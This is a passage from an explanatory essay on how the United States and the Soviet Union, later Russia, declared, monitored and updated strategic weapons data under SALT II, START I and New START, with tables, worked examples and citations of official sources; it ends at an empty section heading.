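The number required was partly an estimate because it depended on how many submarines had gone to sea. The CIA believed that five new submarines, with 72 launch tubes in total, had begun trials in the previous six months or were about to. Adding these to the original 51 gave 123 launchers on which work should have been complete or under way by late October. Analysts saw activity at sites with 108 launchers. They had photographed one of the five submarines only while it was fitting out, and assumed it would sail by the end of the month. For another, they relied partly on a Soviet notification, so they were using Soviet statements as evidence as well as checking them.

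Graybeal, the commissioner at the time, later ranked dismantling among the four most important American complaints under SALT I. But he also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that monitoring every detail of nearly dismantled sites used up resources that intelligence agencies needed for more pressing problems. These views are compatible because dozens of launchers missing a deadline was worth raising, even though scrap metal left beside a ruined silo posed little threat.

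### How confident were the Americans?

In October 1979, while the Senate was considering SALT II, its Select Committee on Intelligence published *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (1979), a short public summary of a classified report. The committee found that the United States could monitor most counting provisions with high or high-moderate confidence, as long as Soviet practices stayed the same. It considered limits on the quality of weapons far harder to monitor, though it still had high to moderate confidence for most of them. It had only low confidence for some provisions, which the public version does not identify. These ratings describe the chance of detection or the margin of error, not how much an undetected violation would matter.

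The committee acknowledged that American intelligence had underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was deploying some weapons and overestimated others. The best-known overestimate was the "missile gap", the belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs. The committee judged that estimates had improved since 1970, thanks to better satellites and analysis.

Critics of the treaty who feared concealment could find support in the same document. The committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment and deception, and perhaps to add more. The treaty allowed measures that hindered monitoring if they fell short of "deliberate concealment", and it did not specify which collection systems counted as national technical means.

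The SS-19, the missile at the centre of the SALT I quarrel over size, was another grievance. American intelligence had not expected the Soviet Union to fit it into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. It had also underestimated the range of a new Soviet submarine missile. The United States had allowed the Soviet Union more missile submarines partly because Soviet boats were at a geographical disadvantage, and the longer range made that disadvantage less important.

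The committee also warned that the ability to detect cheating would be of little use without the will to pursue it. Under SALT I, intelligence about possible violations had sometimes been withheld for a time from officials who needed it.

In a February 1978 report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the administration called the treaty "adequately verifiable" by the usual American standard of timely detection, but did not claim that it could see everything. It argued that cheating on several provisions at once would raise the chance of discovery. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, similarly wrote in a letter of 1 August 1979, printed in the committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), that his agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviet Union could not gain a substantial advantage by cheating. For the few others, he expected the risk of discovery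 to make cheating unattractive.

The United States had recently lost its monitoring stations in Iran, and Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, would not endorse SALT II until experts in Washington had briefed him. He then told senators he was satisfied that no militarily significant violation could go undetected.

Some of what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said about concealment helped the administration. The committee pointed out that without a treaty, the Soviet Union could hide whatever it liked. It also credited persistent American complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission with halting an expansion of Soviet concealment.

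The administration had the stronger argument about the declared table. American analysts knew how many silos the Soviet Union had but misjudged what it could put in them, which made the SS-19 a serious surprise. That mistake is a good reason to doubt limits on missile size, which rely on measurement and prediction, but a weaker reason to doubt the declared total of 1,398. The table's MIRV lines fall in between, because analysts could count the silos but had to infer which missiles were in them.

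### Did the two counts agree?

None of these documents compares the Soviet table with an American count for the same date, but the CIA figures for February 1975 allow an indirect test of the largest Soviet number.

The CIA counted 1,607 ICBM launchers, of which 209 were for the old SS-7 and SS-8. The Soviet Union was then dismantling launchers of these types in exchange for submarine tubes. Subtracting the 209 leaves 1,398, exactly the number that the Soviet Union declared for November 1978. The calculation assumes that the Soviet Union had dismantled all 209 by then and had not added or removed any others. This is plausible, because the declared 950 submarine tubes implied 210 retirements and SALT I barred new silos.

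The 1975 tables also explain the American estimate of 1,618 in 1972. That figure included 11 of the silos that the CIA later decided were probably for command and control. Without them, the total is 1,607.

The close match suggests that both sides counted the same objects by the same rules. But the two figures are not fully independent, because the American estimate of 1,618 was public and the two governments had discussed the control silos. Soviet officials could have used this to work out roughly what the Americans expected to see.

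The bomber figures can be compared only loosely. The CIA estimated that there were 105 Tupolev-95s and roughly 85 Myasishchevs, including tankers, or about 190 aircraft in all. The Soviet Union declared 156 heavy bombers, and the treaty mentions 31 Myasishchev tankers. If the 156 excludes those tankers, adding them gives a Soviet total of 187. The totals are close, but the CIA thought there were about 50 tankers, not 31. Either the force had changed in four years or analysts had mistaken some bombers for tankers. For submarines and MIRVed missiles, the 1975 figures are too early to be useful, because both forces were growing quickly.

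A CIA table for late 1978 would be a much better test. Much of the other evidence was classified when the Senate debated the treaty, including the intelligence committee's full report and a top-secret account of every compliance question, dated 20 July 1979. The published hearings also have gaps at important points. Glenn asked whether the United States could monitor the addition of a third stage to the SS-20, which would turn that shorter-range missile into an ICBM. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the question, but Vance's answer is deleted.

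Graybeal defended this kind of secrecy, telling senators that Soviet uncertainty about what the United States could see was one of the best deterrents to cheating. The secrecy also meant that the American public had to rely on official assurances that the declared figures were right.

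## What did the START I memorandum list, site by site?

In the START I memorandum, the United States and the Soviet Union listed their weapons base by base, with map coordinates for the sites and measurements of the weapons. The SALT II table did not give enough information to locate a silo.

Both sides gave figures for 1 September 1990, eleven months before they signed the treaty on 31 July 1991. They chose the September date late in 1990 so that each would have time to study the other's figures before signing, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

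### Four sections and ten annexes

The START I memorandum opens with four sections of totals. Section I gives the number of warheads that the treaty counts for each type of missile and bomber, and the throw-weight of each missile. Section II gives the national totals that fall under the main ceilings. Section III covers missiles that count as carrying fewer warheads than before, such as the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine missile that went from seven to three. Section IV totals other restricted items, including test launchers, training launchers and spare missiles for mobile launchers. The annexes follow:

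| Annex | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | ICBMs and their launchers, by base and location |
| B | SLBMs and their launchers, by base and location |
| C | Heavy bombers and former heavy bombers, by base and location |
| D | ICBMs and SLBMs at space launch sites |
| E | Eliminated facilities (empty at signature) |
| F | Technical data on missiles and mobile launchers |
| G | Technical data on bombers, and features that distinguish one version from another |
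| H | Technical data on long-range nuclear cruise missiles carried by bombers |
| I | Other lists, such as weapon names, rocket-motor plants and inspectors' points of entry |
| J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements |

The memorandum showed a missing number in three ways. "NONE" meant that a party currently had no such item or facility. A dash meant that the category did not apply to that party, and a blank meant that the data did not exist yet but the party would supply it later. An analyst could disprove "NONE" with a single photograph but could not test a blank, because the party had not yet declared anything.

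### From one base to the national total

*The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1991) defines a silo base as an area with one or more groups of silo launchers and one maintenance facility. Annex A listed weapons and equipment under these sites, with figures for each missile type.

One line in Annex A concerned Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Under the base's maintenance facility, the United States had declared one silo training launcher, a full-scale silo for practice, for the Minuteman II missile. In October 1992 the United States and four successor states of the Soviet Union agreed to change this figure to zero. Their agreement, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, also had to change two totals:

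| US training launchers | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II silo trainers at Malmstrom (Annex A) | 1 | 0 |
| Minuteman II, all locations (Annex A) | 4 | 3 |
| All missile types (Section IV) | 11 | 10 |

The three lines show how the figures for each site added up to the data base's totals. Malmstrom's supposed trainer was one of four for the Minuteman II, so other locations had three. The remaining seven of the original eleven were for other types of missile. The figures for deployed missiles added up in the same way, from individual bases to the totals at the front of Annex A and then to those in Section II. Anyone with the document could repeat the addition and trace a disputed total to a particular base.

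The SALT II table had no line for training launchers at all. Under START I, an analyst could dispute a single one.

The memorandum gave details below the level of the base, down to groups of silos. In 2005 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that 46 missiles remained at Dombarovsky, a silo base in Russia. *Dombarovsky and START I* (2005) concluded that one group of silos there was already empty, and that the next release of memorandum data would show which one. This mattered because Russia planned space launches from the area, and the treaty required at least 100 kilometres between a space launch facility and a silo base, a rule that nobody could apply with only a national total.

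Annex A could also expose errors that cancel out in a total, but finding undeclared silos still required photographing the rest of the country.

### The totals for September 1990

In 1990 the United States had 2,246 ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,500, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. The treaty's articles, in the US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, limited each side to 2,100 three years after entry into force, 1,900 after five years and 1,600 after seven. To reach the final limit, the United States had to cut 646 and the Soviet Union 900.

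These totals are close to those of November 1978, when the SALT II table implied 2,284 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. But both the definitions and the forces had changed. SALT II counted bombers in storage and mothballs, while START I's main ceiling applied to deployed weapons. The Soviet Union declared no mobile ICBMs in 1978, but by 1990 it had the SS-24 on trains and the SS-25 on road vehicles.

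The START I data also covered heavy missiles, which the SALT II table had left out despite the long dispute over them. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian study from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, says the Soviet Union had 308 heavy ICBMs, all of the type the United States called the SS-18. At ten warheads each, they counted as 3,080 warheads. The treaty limited heavy ICBMs to 154 and their warheads to 1,540, half the Soviet totals.

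The study also puts the treaty's throw-weight ceiling of 3,600 tonnes at 54 per cent of the September 1990 level, evidently the Soviet one. That implies a Soviet total of roughly 6,700 tonnes.

The 2,500 figure was already slightly out of date when the treaty was signed. It included 12 launchers for the SS-N-17 missile on the only submarine of the class Americans called Yankee II. The Soviet Union eliminated these launchers before signing, but they stayed in the memorandum because they had existed on 1 September 1990. The Russian study's count of 62 Soviet missile submarines "by the time of the signing" includes the Yankee II, so its list probably reflects the September data.

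### Declared figures and agreed figures

The parties agreed on every number in the SALT II memorandum but on very few in the START I memorandum. According to the US commentary, listing a figure in START I did not mean that the other side accepted it, unless the text specifically said so. This prevented a party from answering a challenge by saying that the figure was already agreed, as it could have under SALT II.

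The main exception was in Section I, where the parties agreed on the initial throw-weight and the number of warheads attributed to each existing type of missile. Both values were permanent for the SS-18, but the memorandum left space to record changes for other missiles.

It made sense to treat silo and warhead numbers differently, because a party can be wrong about how many silos it has, while the number of warheads attributed to a missile is largely a counting rule. The treaty defines a warhead as "a unit of account" for its limits. Every Soviet heavy ICBM counted as ten warheads, although the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies reported that some carried only one. Finding a single warhead on such a missile would therefore not have shown an error in the data base.

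The gap between counted and real weapons was also large for bombers, whose counting rules were in the treaty itself. Each Soviet bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as eight warheads, up to a limit of 180 aircraft, and each bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one. In mid-1997 Russia had 69 of the first kind and ten of the second, so the treaty total was 69 × 8 + 10 = 562, the figure in the Russian study. By the study's estimate, these aircraft could actually carry 800 weapons.

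The parties could not agree in advance on a warhead number for a missile that did not yet exist, so they counted each new type by the largest number of re-entry vehicles in any of its flight tests, including simulated releases. Some new types also had a minimum, based on how many warheads the missile could lift. They took 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, and rounded down. Under this minimum, a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms that had flown with a single 110-kilogram re-entry vehicle would count as at least four warheads, since 480 ÷ 110 is about 4.4.

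This 40 per cent rule partly addressed Senator Glenn's 1977 concern about missiles that release a few warheads in a test but have room for many more. If a missile's front section had a fundamentally new design, however, the parties had to decide together whether the rule applied.

The SALT II table was useful mainly because it fixed how many weapons each side would have to scrap. START I left most figures unagreed and so gave up that certainty. Its negotiators relied instead on definitions, with more than 120 terms in an annex and detailed rules on when a weapon started to count. For example, a new silo counted as holding a missile, even if it was empty, once crews had finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging began if that came first. The parties could still disagree about the number of silos, but they had much less room to argue about what a silo was. START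 I's approach seems better for a long, detailed list, which is almost certain to contain mistakes.

### Listed in one place, located in another

A satellite would not always find a weapon at its declared location. The United States listed missile submarines operating from Holy Loch in Scotland under a missile facility in Charleston, South Carolina. The treaty barred both sides from basing strategic weapons abroad, and Washington maintained that its Scottish operations were not "basing". On the day the treaty was signed, Secretary of State James Baker wrote to the Soviet foreign minister that the United States intended to end the Holy Loch operations within five months of the treaty's entry into force.

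The memorandum also listed submarines in overhaul under their permanent bases, even when they were in a shipyard. The negotiators did this to keep shipyards out of the treaty, because sensitive equipment there could not be protected during an inspection. They accepted the gap because satellites could generally monitor submarines.

The treaty required each side to keep different categories of bombers, such as those with and without long-range nuclear cruise missiles, at separate air bases. The United States had not yet separated its bombers by September 1990, so its entries in Annex C showed basing that would have to change before the treaty entered into force.

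Road-mobile missiles were the hardest to locate. Their launchers were based in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. But launchers could leave for routine movements within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. An analyst could use the declaration to decide where to start looking and how many launchers to expect, but an empty shelter did not mean the declaration was wrong.

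### How precise was a declared location?

The parties generally gave coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude because the Soviet Union was concerned that greater precision might have military value, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US commentary on Annex J. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two countries had given the coordinates of some facilities to the nearest second.

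The size of a minute on the ground follows from the size of the Earth. Its circumference is about 40,000 kilometres, and a full circle has 360 × 60 = 21,600 minutes, so one minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres. A minute of longitude gets shorter towards the poles, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. At 55 degrees north, slightly south of Moscow, it is:

1.85 km × cos 55° ≈ 1.85 km × 0.574 ≈ 1.06 km

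Coordinates to the nearest minute therefore put a silo inside a rectangle of about 1.9 by 1.1 kilometres, or roughly two square kilometres. The silo is at most about 1.1 kilometres from the rectangle's centre. The two countries also used different models of the Earth's surface, which could add an error of up to 200 metres.

The declared locations were precise enough for checking a known silo field. American analysts only needed to match each declared silo to one in their own records, and an uncertainty of a kilometre or so would rarely cause confusion unless two silos were very close together. Searching two square kilometres for a site they had never noticed was also a small job.

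The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required a party to give coordinates in seconds for locations of the same type or appearance that were within a minute of arc of each other. At 55 degrees north, one second is about 31 metres north to south and 18 metres east to west. Silos and launch control centres were exempt from this rule, but the other side could still object that it could not tell two of them apart. The declaring party then had 15 days to explain the difference or supply more precise coordinates.

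The Soviet concern is understandable, since a warhead has to land close to a hardened silo to destroy it. But the restriction probably kept little from the United States, which could measure positions from its own satellite photographs. The restriction would have been more useful against a country that had no such satellites but obtained the coordinates.

### Diagrams and photographs

An analyst could use the coordinates to find a site and a site diagram to see what should be there. The two sides exchanged the first diagrams on 30 August 1991. Each diagram was drawn to scale and showed the facility's boundary, its road and rail entrances, a reference point and an arrow to true north. It had to include every structure that held declared items, and any other structure that was intended for such items, large enough to hold them and had an entrance large enough to let them in.

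The diagrams were well suited to comparison with satellite images because Annex J required each structure to be drawn in the shape of its footprint or roof, with correct proportions and orientation. For an underground structure, the party had to mark the entrance and outline the part below ground, which ordinary photographs could not show.

For a whole silo base, the parties drew a simplified diagram showing every silo's position, the names of the silo groups and the main roads from the groups to the maintenance facility. For road-mobile deployment areas, and for training facilities and test ranges larger than ten square kilometres, they gave boundary coordinates instead, because a diagram at that scale would have been useless.

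The diagrams went out of date quickly because a party that put up a new building inside a facility did not have to send a revised drawing. It only had to give inspectors an updated copy when they arrived. The negotiators chose this rule to reduce paperwork, but it meant that a new building visible in a satellite image could be missing from the diagram without any breach of the treaty.

Moving a boundary was much harder, which kept a party from redrawing the line to leave out a building it did not want inspected. Under a later amendment, the party had to state what it would do with each excluded structure, and both sides had to agree on the new boundary and on inspections of the excluded area. They settled such cases in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START I's counterpart to the commission that had handled SALT complaints. The US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint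 Statements ("S" Series)* begins with a May 1996 case involving the Teykovo base for road-mobile missiles.

The United States also questioned the diagram of Bershet', a base for rail-mobile missiles, because it omitted some rail spurs. The US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* record that the United States later dropped the matter on the basis of an understanding about the spurs.

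The photographs showed types of weapon and equipment rather than places, so that the other side could recognise them. Annex J specified black-and-white film and a striped measuring gauge beside the object, which had to fill at least 80 per cent of the picture. The parties had to photograph road-mobile launchers without tarpaulins, both with and without a missile. They took most of the pictures at ground level, which probably made them more useful to inspectors than to satellite analysts. But an analyst could use the gauge to work out an object's length and compare it with an overhead image.

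The parties exchanged their first photographs on the day of signature. They also agreed to apply Annex J's rules on diagrams and photographs provisionally before ratification, for 12 months with an option to extend. The United States therefore had Soviet site diagrams more than three years before START I entered into force in December 1994.

### Sites without inspection

The parties had to supply diagrams only for places open to inspection or continuous monitoring, but the memorandum also listed other places. The US commentary describes it as especially significant that the data covered much of each country's strategic weapons infrastructure, including facilities that inspectors had no right to enter. The commentary does not name these facilities, but they probably included some of the places in Annex I where the parties made, stored or tested rocket motors.

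Access could also be partial. At a factory under continuous monitoring, inspectors watched the perimeter and the exits but could not go inside. At rail garrisons, inspectors could not enter the structures used to store re-entry vehicles, and the parties did not have to draw those structures.

A listing without inspection was still useful to a satellite analyst because it recorded what the other side said a site was for, though it did not prove what was inside. Such a record would have helped in the 1973 dispute over launch-control posts.

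### Mistakes in the first data

The US commentary noted several errors in the signed documents. The memorandum had swapped the American names for two versions of the Soviet Bison bomber, listing the M-4 as Bison B and the 3MS-2 as Bison A. In Annex J, a cross-reference pointed to the wrong paragraph of the notification rules. These were clerical errors, though the first could have confused anyone matching aircraft to their entries.

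The Soviet Union declared 37 fixed test launchers, while the treaty allowed 25. This was the only figure in Section IV above its limit. It was not a breach, because the limit applied only from entry into force, but the Soviet Union had to destroy 12 launchers before then.

The October 1992 agreement that corrected the Malmstrom entry also raised the Soviet total of spare missiles for mobile launchers from 60 to 66, adding six SS-24s that had been missing from that category. The six were the silo version of the missile, but the SS-24 also came in a rail-mobile version, and a new footnote explained that the total included the silo missiles. Similarly, the United States had 11 spare Peacekeeper missiles in the mobile category, although it had never deployed the Peacekeeper on mobile launchers. In both cases, the category reflected how the treaty classified the missile, not necessarily how the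 country used it.

A separate agreed statement excluded three Bison aircraft from the totals. The Soviet Union had converted them to carry oversized cargo, and the parties accepted that they had no connection with the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy. A satellite analyst who counted every Bison would have had to subtract three before comparing the count with the declaration.

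### What the public could see

Each party could publish all the September 1990 data in the memorandum, along with the photographs, but not the coordinates or site diagrams it had received from the other. At Soviet insistence, the two governments put the coordinates in a separate classified agreement. The diagrams also included coordinates, so the governments did not make them public, although the US government gave copies to the Senate. The treaty required the parties to consult before publishing later data.

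An amendment to Annex J limited the restriction on publishing coordinates and diagrams to the other side's material, so a government could publish its own. The parties also kept some of the messages they exchanged under the treaty confidential, including requests to display bombers in the open for satellites. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists these messages.

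An outsider could therefore check the arithmetic and see how many missiles each named base was supposed to have. This was a great improvement on SALT II, which gave the public ten lines of totals and official assurances. But an outsider who wanted to compare a declared silo with an image had to find the silo without its declared coordinates.

Some of those coordinates were evidently wrong, because the parties also agreed on corrections to them. The US Department of Defense publicly lists "Corrections to Coordinate Data" among the START I agreements, but has withheld the text as confidential.

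## How was the START I data base kept up to date, and what followed when the exchanges ended?

The figures for September 1990 were more than four years old when START I entered into force on 5 December 1994. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty required new figures at once and regular updates afterwards, and the US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* sets out the timetable.

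### Three deadlines

Each party had to supply new data for every category in the memorandum within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, correct as of 5 December 1994. It then had to send a full update within 30 days of the end of each six-month period. The first period began on the first day of the month after entry into force, so the periods ran from January to June and from July to December. Between updates, a party had five days to report any event that changed the data.

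In each half-yearly update, a party had to repeat all its figures for missiles, submarines and bombers, base by base, even where nothing had changed. A later amendment let it replace some of the other annexes, such as those on technical data, with a statement that they had not changed. The repeated figures let the other side check its own records. If it had received every five-day notice and added them up correctly, its running total for each base would match the new declaration.

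The five-day notices also contained map coordinates, which the half-yearly updates did not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, each notice had to contain enough information for the recipient to correct every affected line of the data base. One event needed only one notice, even if it changed several lines.

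In *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, a study for the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Thomson (1992) counted 82 types of notification in this protocol and 22 more in the rules on inspections. The two governments numbered every message and sent it through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication offices set up under a 1987 agreement.

### Before, during and after

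Many notices had to arrive before the event. These were some of the main ones:

| Event | Deadline for telling the other side |
|---|---|
| First missile leaves a new factory | 90 days before |
| A new facility opens, or an existing one changes function | 30 days before |
| Work starts on eliminating or converting a weapon | 30 days before |
| Digging starts on a new silo | 5 days after |
| Crews finish eliminating a launcher or bomber | 5 days after |
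| A deployed mobile launcher moves to another base | 24 hours before departure and 48 hours after arrival |
| A missile outside a launcher arrives at another facility | 48 hours after |
| A bomber's visit to another base passes 24 hours | 8 hours after |

By 1 February each year, each party also had to give the number of weapons of each type it planned to have deployed at the end of that year. The plan was not binding, but a party that expected to exceed it had to give 30 days' notice. SALT II had no such requirement.

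Advance notice helped the other side decide where to point its satellites. Some notices covered events a satellite might miss, such as a submarine leaving a covered dock after its missile tubes had been converted.

The protocol dealt with movements separately because a weapon could be away from its base without being reassigned. The data base listed each bomber at its home base, so if one spent a week at another airfield, the entries for both bases stayed the same, but a satellite photograph of either base would disagree with its entry. The visit notice explained the difference. According to the US commentary, one general purpose of the notices was to help each side understand activities that its satellites had detected.

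Movement notices also helped to enforce limits. Only half of the rail-mobile launchers could be out on routine movements at once, so the owner had to report each departure and return. After a road-mobile launcher moved permanently to another base, the owner had to report where it had been outside the deployment area, giving at least one position for every four days of the journey. Routine trips by road-mobile launchers needed no notice, so an analyst who found one of their shelters empty could not expect a message explaining why.

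A party that thought its nuclear forces were in danger could scatter them and stop sending most notices. It still had to report any eliminations that continued and, under a separate 1988 agreement, missile launches. The data base could therefore go out of date in a serious crisis, when each side most wanted to know where the other's weapons were.

### Six months at an invented base

Suppose a Russian bomber base starts the year with 20 heavy bombers. Suppose also that a bomber sent for elimination comes off the base's entry when it departs, but stays in the national total until crews finish cutting it up.

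| Date | Event | Notice due | Change | Bombers belonging to the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Opening stock | | | 20 |
| 10 February | Three arrive from another base for good | 15 February | +3 | 23 |
| 3–9 March | Two bombers visit from elsewhere | 4 March | 0 | 23 |
| 20 March | Four leave for an elimination facility | 25 March | −4 | 19 |
| 12 May | Two leave for another base for good | 17 May | −2 | 17 |
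| 30 June | Closing stock | 30 July | | 17 |

The half-yearly updates alone would show a fall from 20 to 17, but not the transfer of nine aircraft or the visit of two more. An analyst who had only the January figure and a photograph from early March would see up to five extra bombers and might suspect a false declaration.

From the notices, the analyst expects 25 aircraft on 5 March: 23 that belong there and two visitors. A photograph showing 25 matches the ledger.

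If the data base lists 25 bombers at a Russian base, a photograph showing 21 does not disprove the entry, because the other four might be flying, in hangars or on a short visit elsewhere. The United States could ask Russia to display all the bombers at the base in the open. Each side could make up to seven such requests a year, for bombers or mobile missiles. Russia would have to say within 12 hours how many bombers it could not move because of maintenance or operations, and an analyst could add these to the number on display.

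A photograph showing 28 bombers is more serious. The extra three might be short-term visitors, since Russia does not have to report a visit until 32 hours after arrival. But if a second photograph on 7 March still shows 28 and no notice has come, either Russia has failed to report a visit, other short-term visitors have replaced the first three, or the declared stock is wrong.

Timing can also produce a false alarm. A satellite could photograph the three new arrivals on 12 February, before Russia had to report them. The analyst would have to wait until 15 February before concluding that the data base was wrong.

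The three arrivals must also appear as three departures in another base's ledger. To invent or hide a transfer, Russia would have to falsify at least two entries consistently, and American satellites could photograph both bases. This check would not detect a bomber that was never in any ledger.

### Correcting the record

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could change the memorandum without a formal treaty amendment, as long as the change did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. It used this power to update technical details as well as to correct totals. The US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* and the agreements published with it include a new footnote that gives the length of the SS-18 in its canister as 35.7 metres for two versions and 38.9 metres for a third. An inspector or analyst with only one length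 might have mistaken a correctly declared missile for a new type.

The commission also changed the format of the data. On 19 December 1991, days before the Soviet Union dissolved, its two delegations agreed that the first update would identify each parking site for missile trains, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*. The sites needed names because either side could ask the other to display the launchers at a particular site.

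Some omissions were discovered by chance. Russian inspectors noticed a dummy Poseidon, an American submarine missile, at a museum in the Washington Navy Yard. It had stood there since 1980, but the United States had left it off its list of missiles on display. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) records that in December 1995 the American delegation called this an oversight and promised to add the dummy at the next update. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that a party could overlook a full-sized dummy missile in its own capital for the first year of the treaty.

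In the same statement, the United States said it had redrawn the site diagram of the Vandenberg test range in California to put an above-ground launcher inside the area open to inspection. Once the two sides agreed on a new boundary for a facility, its owner had to send a notice within five days of the change taking effect. Within another 48 hours, the owner had to supply a revised diagram of the facility and a separate diagram of the part it had cut out, so the other side kept a record of what the old boundary had enclosed.

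The commission did not settle every argument. The United States still had 26 first stages of the Minuteman I, a retired missile, and reported their number and location every six months. Russia accepted this arrangement but still said the missiles were Minuteman IIIs, because the first stages had the same dimensions. The Americans put identifying decals on them and pointed out that the treaty did not limit stored missiles of either type, so the disagreement had no practical effect. If the dispute had been over a weapon that the treaty limited, the two sides would have had different totals.

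### One Soviet inventory becomes four

When the Soviet Union broke up, its strategic weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four took on its START obligations in a protocol signed in Lisbon on 23 May 1992, and all but Russia promised to give up nuclear weapons. Each then declared the weapons on its own territory. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997) describes a twice-yearly exchange among five parties.

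The commission adapted its procedures so that an agreement could go ahead with the signatures of the United States and one other party. The remaining parties received the text and had 30 days to accept it or object. If a government did not reply, it was counted as consenting unless a signatory had asked for an explicit answer. Kazakhstan, for example, did not have to attend every discussion of other countries' equipment, but it could be bound by a text it had never discussed.

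The State Department added up the four declarations to get a total for the former Soviet Union, which no party had declared. The figures below cover deployed missiles with their launchers, and deployed bombers. They come from the Federation of American Scientists' *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1999), the US State Department's *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2001) and the department's fact sheets of 2005 and 2009. The first line repeats the totals for 1990.

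| Date | Russia | Ukraine | All former Soviet parties | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | – | – | 2,500 | 2,246 |
| January 1999 | 1,422 | 87 | 1,509 | 1,480 |
| July 2001 | 1,198 | 13 | 1,211 | 1,299 |
| January 2005 | 981 | 0 | 981 | 1,225 |
| January 2009 | 814 | 0 | 814 | 1,198 |

Between 1990 and 2009 the former Soviet total fell by about two-thirds and the American total by almost half. Belarus and Kazakhstan had nothing left to declare by January 1999, but the data base still listed them ten years later. Their zero entries were useful because a single photograph of a deployed missile in either country would have disproved that country's entry.

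The data also showed how close each side was to the limit of 6,000 counted warheads, which it had to meet by 5 December 2001, seven years after entry into force. On 31 July 2001 the former Soviet parties had 5,988. The United States had 7,013, so it had to remove more than a thousand from the count in about four months.

A reader could infer much about Ukraine's forces from a few totals. In January 1999 the treaty counted 784 warheads for Ukraine, 440 of them on missiles. If all its missiles were SS-24s, which counted as ten warheads each, it had 44 of them. That leaves 43 bombers for the other 344 warheads, or eight per bomber, which is the treaty's figure for Soviet bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

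But these totals could include warheads that a country no longer had. In notes to data for January 2000, the Arms Control Association explained that all of Ukraine's nuclear warheads had already gone to Russia. They stayed in Ukraine's total until it destroyed the missiles and bombers meant to carry them. The 130 warheads counted for Ukraine in July 2001 were therefore based on its 13 remaining launchers, although it had no nuclear warheads.

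Russia's figures had a similar gap. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), a website that tracks the country's arsenal, reported that Russia had 811 launchers and 3,906 warheads under START rules in July 2009, but put the actual numbers at 631 and 2,822. Under START, a launcher generally counted until its owner eliminated it by the agreed procedures. This made the figures poor estimates of the working force but easier to check, because it is easier to see from a satellite whether a silo still exists than whether anyone intends to use it.

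### Fourteen months without data

START I expired on 5 December 2009, and its successor, New START, did not enter into force until 5 February 2011. Between those dates, the United States and Russia still had to report missile launches under a 1988 agreement, but no treaty obliged them to exchange half-yearly updates or report changes in the number and location of their weapons. American monitors also left Votkinsk, the Russian factory where they had counted mobile missiles leaving the plant. In November 2009 Senator Jon Kyl warned that the United States would "lose a significant source of information" about Russian forces, and that Russia would lose information too.

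The old data lost their value only gradually, however. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2011 that they would stay useful as long as the two countries kept the same weapons in service. It reported that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. At that rate, the gap in exchanges would have left seven or eight new missiles unreported. This is a small error for a force of several hundred, but it would grow every year, and faster if production rose.

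New START restored the exchanges with some changes. The first set of data, correct as of 5 February 2011, was due by 22 March, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). In the treaty's first 11 months the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, about five a day.

New START's main improvement to the data base was to require serial numbers for every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber it limited, whereas START I had required them only for mobile ICBMs. At the invented base, the closing entry would have listed each of the 17 aircraft instead of giving only the total. If Russia had secretly swapped one bomber for another, the list would have been wrong even though the total was still right. Satellites could not usually have read the serial numbers, so this check depended on inspectors. New START also dropped the notices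 for exercises in which mobile missiles left their bases.

The change from START to New START interrupted the published record. The State Department listed 516 deployed Russian missiles and bombers for 1 September 2011, 295 fewer than the START figure for July 2009. The drop does not necessarily mean that Russia scrapped 295 weapons, because New START left empty launchers, which START had counted, out of the deployed total. Including non-deployed launchers and bombers, Russia had 871.

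The public also received much less. Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first fact sheet contained "just six numbers", three for each country. The START I fact sheets had broken the totals down by type of missile and bomber, showing, for example, that Russia had 104 SS-18s in January 2009.

### Suspension and expiry

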